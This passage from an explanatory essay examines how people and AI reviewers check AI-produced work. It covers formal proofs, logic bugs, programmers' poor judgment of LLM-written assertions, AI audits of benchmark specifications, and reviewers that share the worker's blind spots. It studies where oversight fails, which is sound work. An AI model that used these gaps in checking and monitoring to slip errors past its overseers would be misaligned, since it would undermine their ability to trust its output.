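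Using existing tests meant nobody had to write a new statement for each library, which removed one source of mistakes but also limited what the proofs could show. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover particular starting points in the libraries, running on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but not wrong answers in general.

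The officer's conversion program could pass such a proof and still treat an unlabelled column as ng/mL. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes errors like this as logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can rule one out only after somebody states the rule explicitly, for example "reject any figure without a unit".

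Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right statement, model and assumptions. Their company sells verification services and benefits if people believe this, but the evidence on formal statements supports their claim.

### How well people check formal statements

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a study that asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Because an assertion is far shorter than the program, some researchers have hoped that people could check assertions instead of whole programs.

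In one example from the paper, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion was supposed to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it would ignore the closest pair in a list that contained 2 twice.

The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident about both. AI-written explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did. The participants knew that judging the assertions was their whole job, so neglect can't explain the result. They misread the assertions, and more time with the same material might not have helped.

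People who write formal statements also make mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write programs and prove them correct. The agents found errors in 80 of its 161 human-written statements, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding.

Proving and reviewing catch different mistakes. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes 14 errors in the formal statements for a set of 300 programming problems. Reviewers alone found nine of them, proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three. In the nine cases that only reviewers found, a machine had already correctly accepted a proof that two versions of the statement agreed, but both versions were wrong. The officer would get the same false reassurance if she checked her table against a chart made from it.

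### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Sosso's audit shows that AI systems can find errors that experts have missed in a routine-looking part of their own work. But an AI reviewer adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI system that did the work. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of units wrong. If a second system catches 90% of errors of every kind, 0.2% of units will still be wrong. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, and the second system catches 90% of only the other half, 1.1% will still be wrong. Adding more reviewers with the same misunderstanding could not bring the rate below 1%.

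Using a different model as the reviewer may help, but giving the reviewer different information or a different job may matter more. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) uses one model to translate a formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original requirement. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. Because the translator sees only the formal statement, it can't repeat what the statement's author meant to write.

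Sosso's agents tried to prove that their own formal statements matched the benchmark's, and when this was impossible, they had to explain why with arguments or counterexamples. A reviewer who only reads never has a failed proof to explain. This may be one reason the AI reviewers of instruction files described earlier found so few of the problems that people had raised, though the tasks were also very different.

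The officer could apply both ideas by giving a second AI system the original surveys but not the first system's table. The second system would extract the averages and units itself, and ordinary software would compare the two tables. She would then check any entries that differed. Matching entries could still be wrong, since both systems might misread the same blurred scan.

### When a remedy moves the lapse

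All these remedies take attention from something else. If the officer spends ten minutes auditing conversions, she may spend ten minutes less on the argument, which is more likely to be wrong. This is a good reason to keep routine checks short and let software do them where it can, but under the allocation formula a short check is still often better than none.

People may also relax because they know about the extra check. If one careful reviewer catches 80% of errors, two who work independently and just as carefully would catch 96%. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, together they catch 75%, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone.

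A remedy can also leave the difficult decision for later, when people are no more careful. People in Yan's experiment who wrote permission rules in advance mostly chose "ask", then approved the agent's requests when it asked. A proof checker means that people have to check the statement instead of the proof. This is a clear improvement if the statement is short and somebody reads it properly, but if it depends on thousands of lines of definitions that everyone assumes somebody else has checked, the lapse has only moved from the proof to the definitions.

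To find out whether a remedy has helped, an office has to measure errors in the whole task, not just in the part that now gets more attention. Suppose 2% of reports have a wrong unit, 10% have a flaw in the argument, and either would do 100 units of harm. Before a new conversion check, the officer catches 40% of the wrong units and 70% of the flawed arguments, so her expected loss per report is

2% × 60% × 100 + 10% × 30% × 100 = 4.2.

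With the new check, she catches 80% of the wrong units, but she is more rushed and catches only half of the flawed arguments:

2% × 20% × 100 + 10% × 50% × 100 = 5.4.

An audit of the conversions alone would count the new check as a success, even though her reports had become worse.
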